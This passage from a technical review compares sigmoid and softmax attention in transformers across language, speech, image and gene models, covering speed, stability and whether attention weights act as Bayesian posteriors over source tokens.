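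Only one of the four methods needed the bias. This is plausible because a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 patches gives only 196 tokens, so the attention weights initially sum to about 100 rather than 2,000. ReLU and several other functions also matched softmax on images with LayerScale and query-key normalization, so this result is not specific to sigmoid attention. But in speech recognition, ReLU was unstable and did worse.

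For speech, the team trained models with 255 million parameters on 960 hours of recorded speech. They tuned the softmax models first, then switched to sigmoid attention and added LayerScale and query-key normalization for stability. The tuning favoured softmax, though the additions may have helped sigmoid. Word error rates were about 2.3% on clear recordings and 5.4% on difficult ones. With each of three position encodings, the sigmoid model's rate was 0.1 percentage points higher on the clear recordings and 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on the difficult ones.

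Parity in speech was more fragile than these numbers suggest:

- With one position encoding, called CAPE, removing query-key normalization made training unstable.
- In models with post-norm, trained on 100 hours of speech, the error rate on difficult recordings was about 2 points higher than with softmax, even in the best sigmoid versions.
- On recordings longer than 30 seconds, which is longer than any in training, results depended on the position encoding. Sigmoid attention was better with RoPE (8.6% against 9.5%) and worse with ALiBi (9.1% against 8.6%).
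- In a conformer, which combines attention with convolutions, the error rate on those long recordings was 10.2% with sigmoid attention and 7.1% with softmax. It rose to 54.9% when the model learned its own bias instead of using −log n.

A learned bias does not adjust when a recording is longer than those in training, whereas −log n does. As the last result shows, the bias has to change with input length, especially if the model will later be used on longer inputs.

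Ramapuram and colleagues also trained tiny transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the model received 20 numbers and 20 markers showing which numbers to add. Sigmoid and softmax attention got worse at a similar rate as the number of marked items increased, although sigmoid should have had an advantage because it can return a sum directly. The softmax model had eight heads and a feed-forward layer, which may have been enough to recover the sum from an average.

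In the other task, the model had to decide whether the first two symbols of a sequence appeared together again later. Sigmoid attention learned this from less data, and the team estimates that softmax would have needed four to five times as many examples. They ran the test six times, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. They suggest that softmax is biased towards single tokens, but can't explain why its eight heads don't compensate for this.

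### How much faster is it?

Sigmoid and softmax attention require the same number of arithmetic operations per score, so the speed difference comes from moving data around on the chip. Fast attention programs split a long text into blocks. With softmax, they have to keep track of the largest score and the running sum across blocks, because every weight depends on the total. Sigmoid attention doesn't need this tracking because each weight depends only on its own score.

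Ramapuram and colleagues wrote FlashSigmoid by adapting FlashAttention2, a widely used program for softmax attention. On Nvidia's H100 chips, the attention step alone ran about 17% faster than with FlashAttention2 when running a trained model, and about 7% faster during training. The gain for a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. An image model with 10,000 tokens per image ran about 8% faster once trained and 4% faster during training. With 4,096 tokens, the gains were 4.4% and 2.7%.

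The speedup is larger in the language models. At 7 billion parameters, Ramapuram and colleagues report 3.4 seconds per training step with sigmoid attention and 3.85 seconds with softmax. However, these runs did not use FlashAttention, so they don't measure how much time sigmoid attention would save over a well-optimized softmax model. The extra normalization in hybrid-norm also reduces the speedup. When only the sigmoid model uses it, that model is reliably faster than softmax from about 1,000 tokens in left-to-right models, but only from about 10,000 tokens when every token attends to every other.

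### Gene data, where sigmoid did better

*Better Models, Faster Training*, by a team at Merck, provides the most favourable results for sigmoid attention. Its models represent a cell as a sequence of its active genes and are trained to predict what is missing when 15% of the genes are hidden. The team expected sigmoid attention to suit this task because several regulators can act on one gene at once, and softmax makes them compete for weight.

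One comparison used four models with 160 million parameters, trained on data from 131.6 million cells. There was one model for each combination of attention type (sigmoid or softmax) and input length (2,048 or 4,096 tokens). On six new datasets, sigmoid attention had the lower loss in 11 of 12 comparisons. At 4,096 tokens, the difference was between 0.011 and 0.035. The sigmoid model's representations also grouped cells of the same type more tightly on all six datasets, and on a dataset of heart cells, the average distance between cell types was 25% greater than with softmax. However, automatic grouping of the cells matched their known types better with sigmoid on only four of the six datasets.

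The confidence intervals for these losses are tiny, but they cover only the variation from hiding different genes and testing on different cells. Each model was trained once, with the same seed. A second run might give a different loss, and the intervals don't measure how different. All six datasets test the same trained models, so the consistent results are encouraging but aren't six independent tests.

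The Merck team then compared stability under deliberately harsh conditions, with 8,192 tokens and no gradient clipping, the standard practice of shrinking any gradient above a set size. The softmax model learned normally for 40,000 steps, but its training had collapsed by about step 55,600. Its gradients grew from about 100 to 1,600,000, and the largest score in its first layer grew from about 20 to 230,000,000. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps without trouble.

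The paper explains this by the slope of the sigmoid function, which is never more than 0.25, but that can't be the whole explanation, because softmax has the same property. Under both rules, a small change in a token's score changes its weight w at a rate of w(1 − w), which is at most 0.25. Softmax also changes the other tokens' weights, but the combined rate of all these changes is at most 2w(1 − w), or 0.5. The problem in the softmax run was that the scores became enormous, so training must have made the queries and keys far too large. Query-key normalization would have limited the scores, but the paper doesn't list it among the settings for these models.

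The stress test shows that sigmoid attention can tolerate conditions that softmax can't. With gradient clipping, all four main models trained smoothly, so the test doesn't show that softmax is unstable in normal use. The result is also consistent with the spikes that Ramapuram and colleagues saw in sigmoid language models. Sigmoid attention is most at risk early in training, when its outputs can be too large, while this softmax model failed late, after its scores had grown.

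### A small language model where softmax stayed ahead

Li (2026), in *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction*, compared sigmoid and softmax attention in language models with 123 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. All the models used query-key normalization and were trained on 512-token texts for three passes through a dataset of 1 billion tokens. The sigmoid bias was −log of the number of tokens available at each position, so it also suited early positions, where a constant bias would be far too low.

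Li ran each version once, and softmax had lower perplexity than sigmoid both with RoPE (22.08 against 22.44) and with no position encoding (23.40 against 24.60). The differences in loss are 0.016 and 0.050.

The paper is mainly about saving memory. A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and deleting some of them makes room for longer texts. Li added a trained gate to each token. During training, the gate reduces the token's score and value. In use, the model deletes tokens whose gate is below a threshold. Under sigmoid attention, reducing one token's weight leaves the others unchanged, so the gradual reduction in training should prepare the model for deletion better than it would under softmax.

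The results fit this idea. With RoPE, the sigmoid model deleted 19.8% of its stored tokens and had a perplexity of 22.42, no worse than before. The softmax model deleted 19.2%, and its perplexity rose to 22.51. But H₂O, an existing deletion method that keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention, gave the ordinary softmax model a perplexity of 22.15 with the same amount of memory. So softmax still did better overall, although sigmoid did better with Li's gates.

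Sigmoid attention was also not more robust to deletion in general. When Li removed half of the tokens at random, the attention outputs changed about three times as much with sigmoid as with softmax. The benefit appeared only when the model had learned which tokens to delete.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a match. Ramapuram and colleagues compare the training losses of their language models using curves on a plot whose axis runs from 1.6 to 2.8. A gap of 0.016, like the one Li found with RoPE, would take up about 1% of the plot's height, and it would probably not show in an average over nine tests either. Both studies could be right if sigmoid attention is very slightly worse. Gu and colleagues also found small differences, which favour sigmoid at 60 million parameters and softmax at 1 billion.

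Position encoding explains more. ALiBi reduces the weight of distant tokens from the start, and RoPE does not. In Apple's 1-billion-parameter language models, sigmoid attention scored below softmax in every comparison with RoPE, and Li's models with RoPE fit the same pattern. However, sigmoid attention with RoPE did about as well as softmax in the single-layer language model with a bias of −10 and in the main speech models. In Li's models, the gap between sigmoid and softmax was about three times as large without any position encoding. These results are what we would expect if sigmoid attention collects a little from every token unless something prevents it, but comparisons of single runs can't establish that.

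The bias matters as well. The sigmoid model of Li and colleagues learned more slowly than softmax, but it had no bias, so it is not a fair test of the version that Ramapuram and colleagues recommend. The memory study, by a different Li, is a better test because its models had both a suitable bias and query-key normalization. They lacked hybrid-norm, but it is not obvious that they needed it with texts of only 512 tokens.

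The gene models differ from language models in ways that could favour sigmoid attention. Each gene can attend to all the others, so a single bias of −log n is right for every position, whereas in a left-to-right model the number of available tokens changes with position. Li's bias corrected for this, but softmax still did better. Another possible explanation is that gene data contain more cases with several relevant tokens, as the Merck team argues. Their experiments can't separate this from other differences, such as predicting hidden items rather than the next one. A test on the same data with a known number of regulators per gene would be more informative.

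Training time could also matter. Li's models were trained on about 3 billion tokens, a hundredth as many as Apple's 1-billion-parameter models. If sigmoid attention learns more slowly at first and then catches up, short experiments would make it look worse than it is. None of these studies trained a small model for long enough to test this.

### Sigmoid weights in released models

Some released language models use sigmoid functions in their attention layers, but the known examples use them only as gates. The output gate in Qwen3-Next and the sink term in OpenAI's gpt-oss models both scale the result of ordinary softmax attention, so a higher score for one token still lowers the weights of the others.

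Ramapuram and colleagues took hybrid-norm from existing designs, and cite xAI's Grok-1 as an example. Hybrid-norm works with either softmax or sigmoid attention, so a model that uses it does not necessarily have sigmoid weights.

No released large language model is clearly known to weight its tokens by sigmoid, though one may exist, since developers don't always describe their attention layers. The largest sigmoid language model in the studies above has 7 billion parameters, and no other group has repeated the comparison with softmax at that size or larger. The evidence for gated softmax is stronger because Qiu and colleagues tested it in models about twice as large.

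There are also practical reasons for caution. A developer would have to train a new model from scratch to save a few per cent of the computing time. According to *Better Models, Faster Training*, FlashSigmoid requires all sequences in a batch to have the same length and does not run on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Merck team wrote its own program, TritonSigmoid, to remove these limits. At best, it ran the attention step 43% faster than FlashAttention2. It shortened the total training time of the 160-million-parameter models by 4% to 9%.

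### The conditions for parity

Sigmoid attention matches softmax, to within about one point on average test scores, in models that researchers train from scratch with the following designs:

- Language models with 1 billion parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, if they have ALiBi, query-key normalization and a bias of −log n, and neither version has hybrid-norm.
- Language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens, if they also have hybrid-norm.
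- Image models with LayerScale, or with a carefully chosen starting point for a learned bias and scale.
- Speech models that normalize the input to each layer and have LayerScale, query-key normalization and a bias that follows the length of the recording, as long as the recordings are no longer than those in training.

For language, the evidence that sigmoid attention matches softmax comes from single comparisons of models with the same design. Softmax leads by 1.4 points when the best available version of each is compared at 2,048 tokens, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the 1-billion-parameter models with RoPE. The question is open for models above 7 billion parameters and for language models trained on texts longer than 4,096 tokens.

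## What equal performance says about the posterior reading

Ramapuram and colleagues found settings where sigmoid models did about as well as softmax models, although sigmoid weights need not sum to one. This suggests an argument against the exclusive reading. If softmax attention works because its weights are a posterior over which token is the source, a model whose weights can't be such a posterior should do worse. The sigmoid models didn't do worse in those settings, so softmax attention must work for some other reason.

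The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Exclusivity is necessary. A model performs well only if its attention weights form a probability distribution over tokens.
- Softmax weights can be written as a posterior. There is a statistical model in which Bayes' rule gives exactly these weights.
- Trained softmax models use their weights as a posterior. The weights follow the evidence about which token is the source, and later layers treat them accordingly.

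Equal performance is direct evidence against the claim that attention weights need to form a posterior, at least for the designs and sizes that researchers have compared. Whether softmax weights can be written as a posterior is a mathematical question, so equal performance doesn't affect it. Chedid's derivation from Gaussian queries is valid however well sigmoid models perform.

Equal performance is only indirect evidence about whether trained softmax models use their weights as a posterior. The success of a sigmoid model shows that another method can work as well, but it doesn't show which method a softmax model uses.

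A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates why equal performance is only weak evidence against the posterior reading. Suppose the odds are even that softmax models use their attention weights as a posterior, and that parity has a probability of 0.6 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. Observing parity then lowers the probability that they do from 0.5 to 0.43. Parity would be strong evidence only if it were very unlikely for a softmax model that uses a posterior, and there is little reason to think it is. Sigmoid and softmax transformers can approximate the same continuous functions, given enough layers, and two models that compute the same function have the same loss even if their attention weights mean different things.

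### What a later normalization removes

Some of the sigmoid models that matched softmax also had hybrid-norm, which rescales the attention output. This can bring back part of what dropping softmax took away. To see how, write M for a head's total mass and aⱼ = wⱼ/M for each token's share of it. The head's output is then

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ = M(a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)

RMSNorm, the normalization in the language models of Ramapuram and colleagues, divides a vector by the root mean square of its components. If we multiply the vector by a positive number M, the root mean square grows by the same factor, so

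norm(M(a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)) = norm(a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)

and the total mass has disappeared. (In practice the formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, which matters only for extremely small outputs.)

If the layer normalizes each head's output separately, the model behaves as if the head had divided its sigmoid weights by their sum. Suppose "chicken" and "duck" have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weights of 0.9 each give (0.9, 0.9) and weights of 0.5 each give (0.5, 0.5), but both outputs become (1, 1) after normalization. Without normalization, a sigmoid head could use the different totals to distinguish "they" from "it". Similarly, three poor matches with weights of 0.018 each produce the same normalized output as three weights of one third.

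With a strongly negative bias, the head becomes almost identical to a softmax head with the same normalization, because small sigmoid weights are nearly proportional to exp(sⱼ). In the running example with b = −10, the shares are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, which match the softmax weights to three decimal places. Equal performance between two such models would be very little evidence about whether relevance is exclusive to one token.

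Normalizing each head also affects the probability readings of softmax, in which the head's output is an expected value, because it keeps only the direction of that value. For example, with equal weights, values of (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4) average to (2, 2), but later layers receive (1, 1) in both cases.

If the layer instead normalizes all heads together, it divides every head's output by the same number, so only a change that all heads share disappears. The 1-billion-parameter models have 32 heads per layer. Suppose all 32 outputs are equally large, and then one head's total mass doubles. After normalization, that head's output is 1.91 times as large as before, and the others shrink by about 4%. Later layers can therefore still use most of the information about a single head's total mass.

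Ramapuram and colleagues don't state which version they used. Their formula adds the normalized output directly to the token's vector, which has the full width of the model. This suggests that the layer acts on all heads together. If so, the sigmoid models with hybrid-norm still didn't have the constraint that softmax imposes on each head.

Some of the evidence for parity doesn't depend on this question. Language models with ALiBi matched at 2,048 tokens without hybrid-norm, and so did the image models. The image models had LayerScale, but it uses the same multipliers for every input, so it preserves differences in total mass. These models also normalize each token's vector before the next layer, but only after adding the attention output to it. Doubling the attention output changes its share of the sum, and normalizing the sum doesn't undo that. These comparisons are the clearest evidence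 that good performance doesn't require weights that sum to one.

### The same answers from different facts

The attention weights of two models can select different parts of the input even when the models perform equally well. Kim and colleagues tested this with bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions. Each answer is a single word, and the dataset lists the sentences, or facts, that support it. The researchers could therefore measure separately how often a model answers correctly and how often its attention picks out the right facts.

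Kim and colleagues compared two main models on 12 types of question, most of which need two or three facts. One applies softmax to all the facts, adds the resulting weighted sum to its query, and repeats. The other assigns a probability to every possible sequence of facts, with extra scores for how well consecutive facts fit together. The table gives percentages for the average and for four of the question types. A model gets credit for the facts only if its most probable sequence is exactly right.

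| Question type | Step by step: answers | Step by step: facts | Joint: answers | Joint: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 87.3 | 46.8 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| Basic deduction | 100 | 59.3 | 100 | 89.5 |
| Basic induction | 97.1 | 91.0 | 97.9 | 85.6 |
| Size reasoning | 86.4 | 3.3 | 92.2 | 3.9 |
| Average | 81.4 | 39.6 | 81.0 | 53.7 |

(The individual results for the step-by-step model's facts average 36.7% rather than 39.6%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The gap between the models is large either way.)

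The joint model and the step-by-step model answer almost equally well on average, but the joint model finds the supporting facts much more often. On basic deduction, both answer every question correctly, although the step-by-step model selects the right sequence of facts only 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues explain that getting the first or last fact right is enough on many tasks. A third model, which scores each fact in the sequence separately, also reaches 100% on basic deduction and finds the right facts 51% of the time.

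Kim and colleagues trained each model 20 times per task. They took the answer percentages from the run that did best on held-out questions, but averaged the fact percentages over the ten best runs. The fact percentages also count only exact sequences, so a model that finds two facts out of three gets no credit. Neither point explains why, on questions with two supporting facts, the joint model's fact percentage is 35 points higher but it answers slightly fewer questions correctly.

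This comparison shows that equal accuracy doesn't imply equally accurate selection, so a softmax model and a sigmoid model with the same loss could differ widely in how well their weights identify the relevant tokens, and either could do better. The comparison itself is not between softmax and sigmoid, because in both models the weights for each step sum to one over the facts.

In a small direct comparison, Ramapuram and colleagues plotted the attention weights of single-head transformers on their addition task, with only one of the 20 numbers marked. By the end of training, sigmoid attention had fewer large weights than softmax and spread its weight more widely. Larger models with eight heads had similar losses with sigmoid and softmax. If the sigmoid weights were probabilities of relevance, they should have been close to zero for all the unmarked numbers once the model had learned the task.

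### Weights of the same form, used differently

Weights that sum to one don't have to function as a posterior. Deng and colleagues showed this in translation by training a model one way and running it another. Both their single-source model and standard attention use softmax weights, but the single-source model averages separate predictions, while standard attention averages the vectors before predicting.

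Models trained on separate predictions did badly when they were run with averaged vectors. A likely reason is that the part of the model that makes the prediction had only received one word's vector at a time, so an average of several was unfamiliar input. The weights were the same in both cases, but they were useful only when the rest of the model treated them as probabilities of separate alternatives. So to know whether a weight functions as a posterior probability, we have to look at what happens after the weighted sum.

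The opposite swap is the best evidence for the exclusive reading. Deng and colleagues took models trained with standard attention, made them predict separately from a few of the highest-weighted words, and averaged the results. The models lost little, and Deng and colleagues suggest that standard attention may approximate a single-source model. The two methods agree when nearly all the weight is on one word, but the weights here were generally more spread out. Their average entropy was 1.24, which, in natural logarithms, is the entropy of an even choice among about 3.5 words. The part of the model that makes the prediction evidently worked with both single words and averages.

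Deng and colleagues also trained the version in which the hidden variable is a mixture of words. It had a perplexity of 7.58, compared with 7.17 for standard attention and 6.34 for the single-source model trained with the exact calculation. They attribute the poor result to a training problem that kept the mixtures too even, so it may not be further support for single sources.

These models used one attention step for each translated word and predicted the word almost immediately afterward. By the researchers' count, the best translation models of 2018, which were transformers, made about 150 attention queries per word. If a transformer head passes an average to the next layer, dozens of later steps can change how the model uses it. The translation results make it plausible that some softmax heads work like a posterior over single tokens, but we can't infer from them how common such heads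 are in a language model.

### Accurate weights that hardly matter

A weight can also be an accurate posterior probability and have almost no effect, because a token's influence depends on its value too. To measure this influence in a softmax head, we can ask how much the output changes if we remove token j. The other tokens then share the whole weight, and the change is

wⱼ × (average of the other values − vⱼ)

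where the average uses the other tokens' weights. Suppose the values are single numbers. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1 makes a difference of only 0.09 if the others average 1.1. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 makes a difference of 0.4 if the others average 1. In a sigmoid head, removing token j simply takes away wⱼvⱼ, so its influence depends on the size of its value and not on how far that value differs from the others.

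Raising one token's score slightly in a softmax head moves the output in proportion to wⱼ(vⱼ − output). When the token's value is close to the output, this has almost no effect on the loss, so training does little to correct the weight. For example, if "chicken" and "hen" have nearly the same value vector, training won't determine how the head divides its weight between them, even if only one is the true source. We should expect weights to approach posterior probabilities only where a wrong weight would change the prediction.

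Models with equal losses can also make different kinds of error. Chedid separates the loss above the best possible level into two parts: the information about the next token that the model's internal summary of the text has lost, and the error of the final step that turns this summary into a prediction. A model that loses 0.05 in its summary and 0.01 in the final step has the same total as one that loses 0.02 and 0.04. A softmax model and a sigmoid model can therefore have equal losses even if attention works better in one of them.

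### Probabilities outside the attention weights

A transformer could also reason with probabilities without representing them as attention weights. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) locates the inference in the feed-forward layers. It describes the transformer as running belief propagation, an algorithm for networks of linked yes-or-no propositions. For each proposition, the algorithm keeps a belief, the current probability that the proposition is true, and repeatedly updates it using the beliefs of neighbouring propositions.

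In Coppola's construction, each position in the sequence stores one proposition's belief. Attention copies the beliefs m₀ and m₁ of two neighbours to that position, and the feed-forward layer combines them:

new belief = σ(w₀ × log-odds(m₀) + w₁ × log-odds(m₁) + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and w₀, w₁ and b are parameters of the feed-forward layer, not attention weights. With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence and an even prior. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7 have odds of 4 and 2.33, which multiply to 9.33, so the new belief is 0.903.

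An attention weight close to 1 then only means that the head reads from that position, where the stored belief can be 0.5 or 0.99. The vectors hold the probabilities, and the attention weights work like addresses. If real transformers work this way, it isn't surprising that sigmoid attention can match softmax, because either rule can give a high weight to the right position and low weights elsewhere.

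Coppola gives a computer-checked proof that every transformer with sigmoid feed-forward layers performs a weighted form of belief propagation on some network. The result holds for any parameters, so even an untrained model with random parameters performs belief propagation in this sense, on a network that doesn't correspond to anything in the text. The general theorem therefore can't show that training produces useful inference.

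A narrower but more informative theorem shows that, with specific parameters, the transformer computes exact posteriors whenever the network has no loops. Coppola also proves that a transformer of this kind can't do so with any other parameters. In an experiment, trained models matched the exact posteriors on new networks to three decimal places. These transformers use sigmoid only in their feed-forward layers and softmax for attention, so none of this tests sigmoid attention. Most current language models don't use sigmoid even in their feed-forward layers.

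### Comparing models with exact posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) directly test whether trained models make correct Bayesian predictions. They use artificial tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, where the exact posterior is known and there are too many possibilities for a model to memorize.

In one task, a secret rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The model sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. After 18 pairs, two outputs remain, and the correct prediction gives each a probability of 0.5. In another task, a process with five hidden states generates symbols, and the model has to track how probable each state is. In a third, the model sees pairs of items and has to recall the partner of a given item.

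For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference, in bits, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the exact prediction. The Mamba architecture updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention. An LSTM is an older recurrent network.

| Architecture | Secret pairing (error) | Hidden states (error) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
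| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

Models without softmax attention can therefore make nearly exact Bayesian predictions. On the secret pairing, even the LSTM does about as well as the transformer. Mamba's lead on hidden states is less certain, because another transformer of almost the same size reached an error of 0.000075 bits. These results are evidence that softmax is not necessary in general. They don't show that sigmoid attention would succeed, because Agarwal and colleagues did not test a transformer that uses it.

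They compared the posteriors with the models' predictions, not with their attention weights. In the secret-pairing task, the weights couldn't be this posterior, because it is over possible answers and the weights are over tokens in the context. Before the first pair is complete, for example, 20 outputs are equally probable, but the model has only one token to attend to. A model can therefore be an excellent Bayesian predictor without any of its heads having a posterior over sources.

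Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention mainly routes information while the feed-forward layers do most of the probabilistic updating, much as in Coppola's account. They trained a linear predictor of the exact posterior's entropy on the vectors before each layer, then applied it to the vectors after that layer. The predictor's accuracy improved most across feed-forward layers. This is weak evidence, because a layer can also make the predictor less accurate just by storing the same information in a different form. They are also inconsistent about whether a positive or a negative number means improvement.

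These transformers still needed attention. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a version without attention in the top two layers, its error on the hidden-state task was only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps but rose to 1.79 bits at 50 steps, compared with 0.029 bits for the full model. So attention can be necessary for correct inference even if its weights aren't the probabilities the model infers.

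### Tests that would separate the readings

The parity experiments compared losses and test scores. To find out what the weights mean, we would have to change the relevant tokens and observe how the model responds. The readings predict different responses:

| Test | Exactly one source | At most one source | Any number, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate a relevant token | The copies compete | The copies compete | Each copy keeps the original weight |
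| Add a strong competitor | The original weight falls | The original weight falls | The original weight stays the same |
| Remove every relevant token | The other tokens share a total of 1 | The null option gets nearly everything | All weights are close to zero |
| Compare with known posteriors | Tokens with a weight of 0.7 are the source 70% of the time | The same, and the null option's weight matches how often there is no source | Tokens with a weight of 0.7 are relevant 70% of the time |
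| Hold the total mass constant | No effect, since it is always 1 | Predictions get worse when there is no source | Predictions get worse when the number of relevant tokens varies |

If the weights are only coefficients in a sum, none of these patterns has to appear, because any weights that produce a useful output will do.

Several of these results follow from the formulas alone. Adding a competing token to a softmax head lowers the other tokens' weights whether or not the model treats the tokens as rivals. It is more informative to check whether the scores also change, which they can because queries and keys contain information about the other tokens after the first layer.

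Sigmoid models are therefore a better place to look for learned exclusivity. Suppose "it" can refer to only one animal, and we add a second animal that fits better. If the sigmoid weight on the first animal falls, the model must have lowered that animal's score, because the formula doesn't force one weight down when another rises. When the pronoun is "they" and refers to both animals, the same model should leave both weights high. A sigmoid model that did both would have learned when tokens exclude each other.

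Duplicating a token tests softmax models in a similar way. If we repeat "chicken" in the running example and the scores stay the same, each copy gets a weight of 0.331, and so does "road". The chicken is now twice as probable as the road, although we have no new evidence for it. To keep the odds even, the model would have to lower the score of each copy by log 2, or about 0.69. If trained models make this adjustment, their weights follow the evidence about what "it" refers to. If they don't, a softmax weight is at best a probability about individual tokens, not about what "it" refers to. In a sigmoid head, two copies with scores of 2 have a combined weight of 1.76. Both scores would have to fall to about −0.24 to keep the combined weight at 0.881, the weight of a single copy.

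If we remove every relevant token, the attention weight in a softmax model should move to an attention sink with a value vector close to zero, rather than to ordinary tokens with large values. In a sigmoid model, the total attention weight should fall.

To compare weights with posteriors, we need data where we know which tokens are relevant, such as the artificial regression tasks of Duranthon and colleagues. We could train full transformers on these tasks, collect all tokens with a weight near 0.7, and check whether about 70% of them are relevant. For sigmoid models, the average sum of the weights should also equal the average number of relevant tokens. Failing these tests could be harmless, though. If all the weights are half as large as they should be and the value vectors are twice as long, the output is correct even though the weights aren't calibrated. It would be more serious if the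 weights ranked the tokens wrongly, or were too high for some texts and too low for others, because longer value vectors can't correct that.

The last test is easy to run on an existing sigmoid model. We divide each head's weights by their sum, then multiply them by that head's average total mass over many texts. This preserves each token's share and the head's typical scale, but the total no longer varies from text to text. If the loss hardly changes, later layers make little use of how much relevant material a head detects, and the difference described by the independent reading has little effect on the model's predictions. If the loss rises mainly on texts where the number of relevant tokens varies, the total mass carries information about that number, as the independent reading implies. The test is pointless in a model that normalizes each head separately, because the total mass never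 reaches the later layers.
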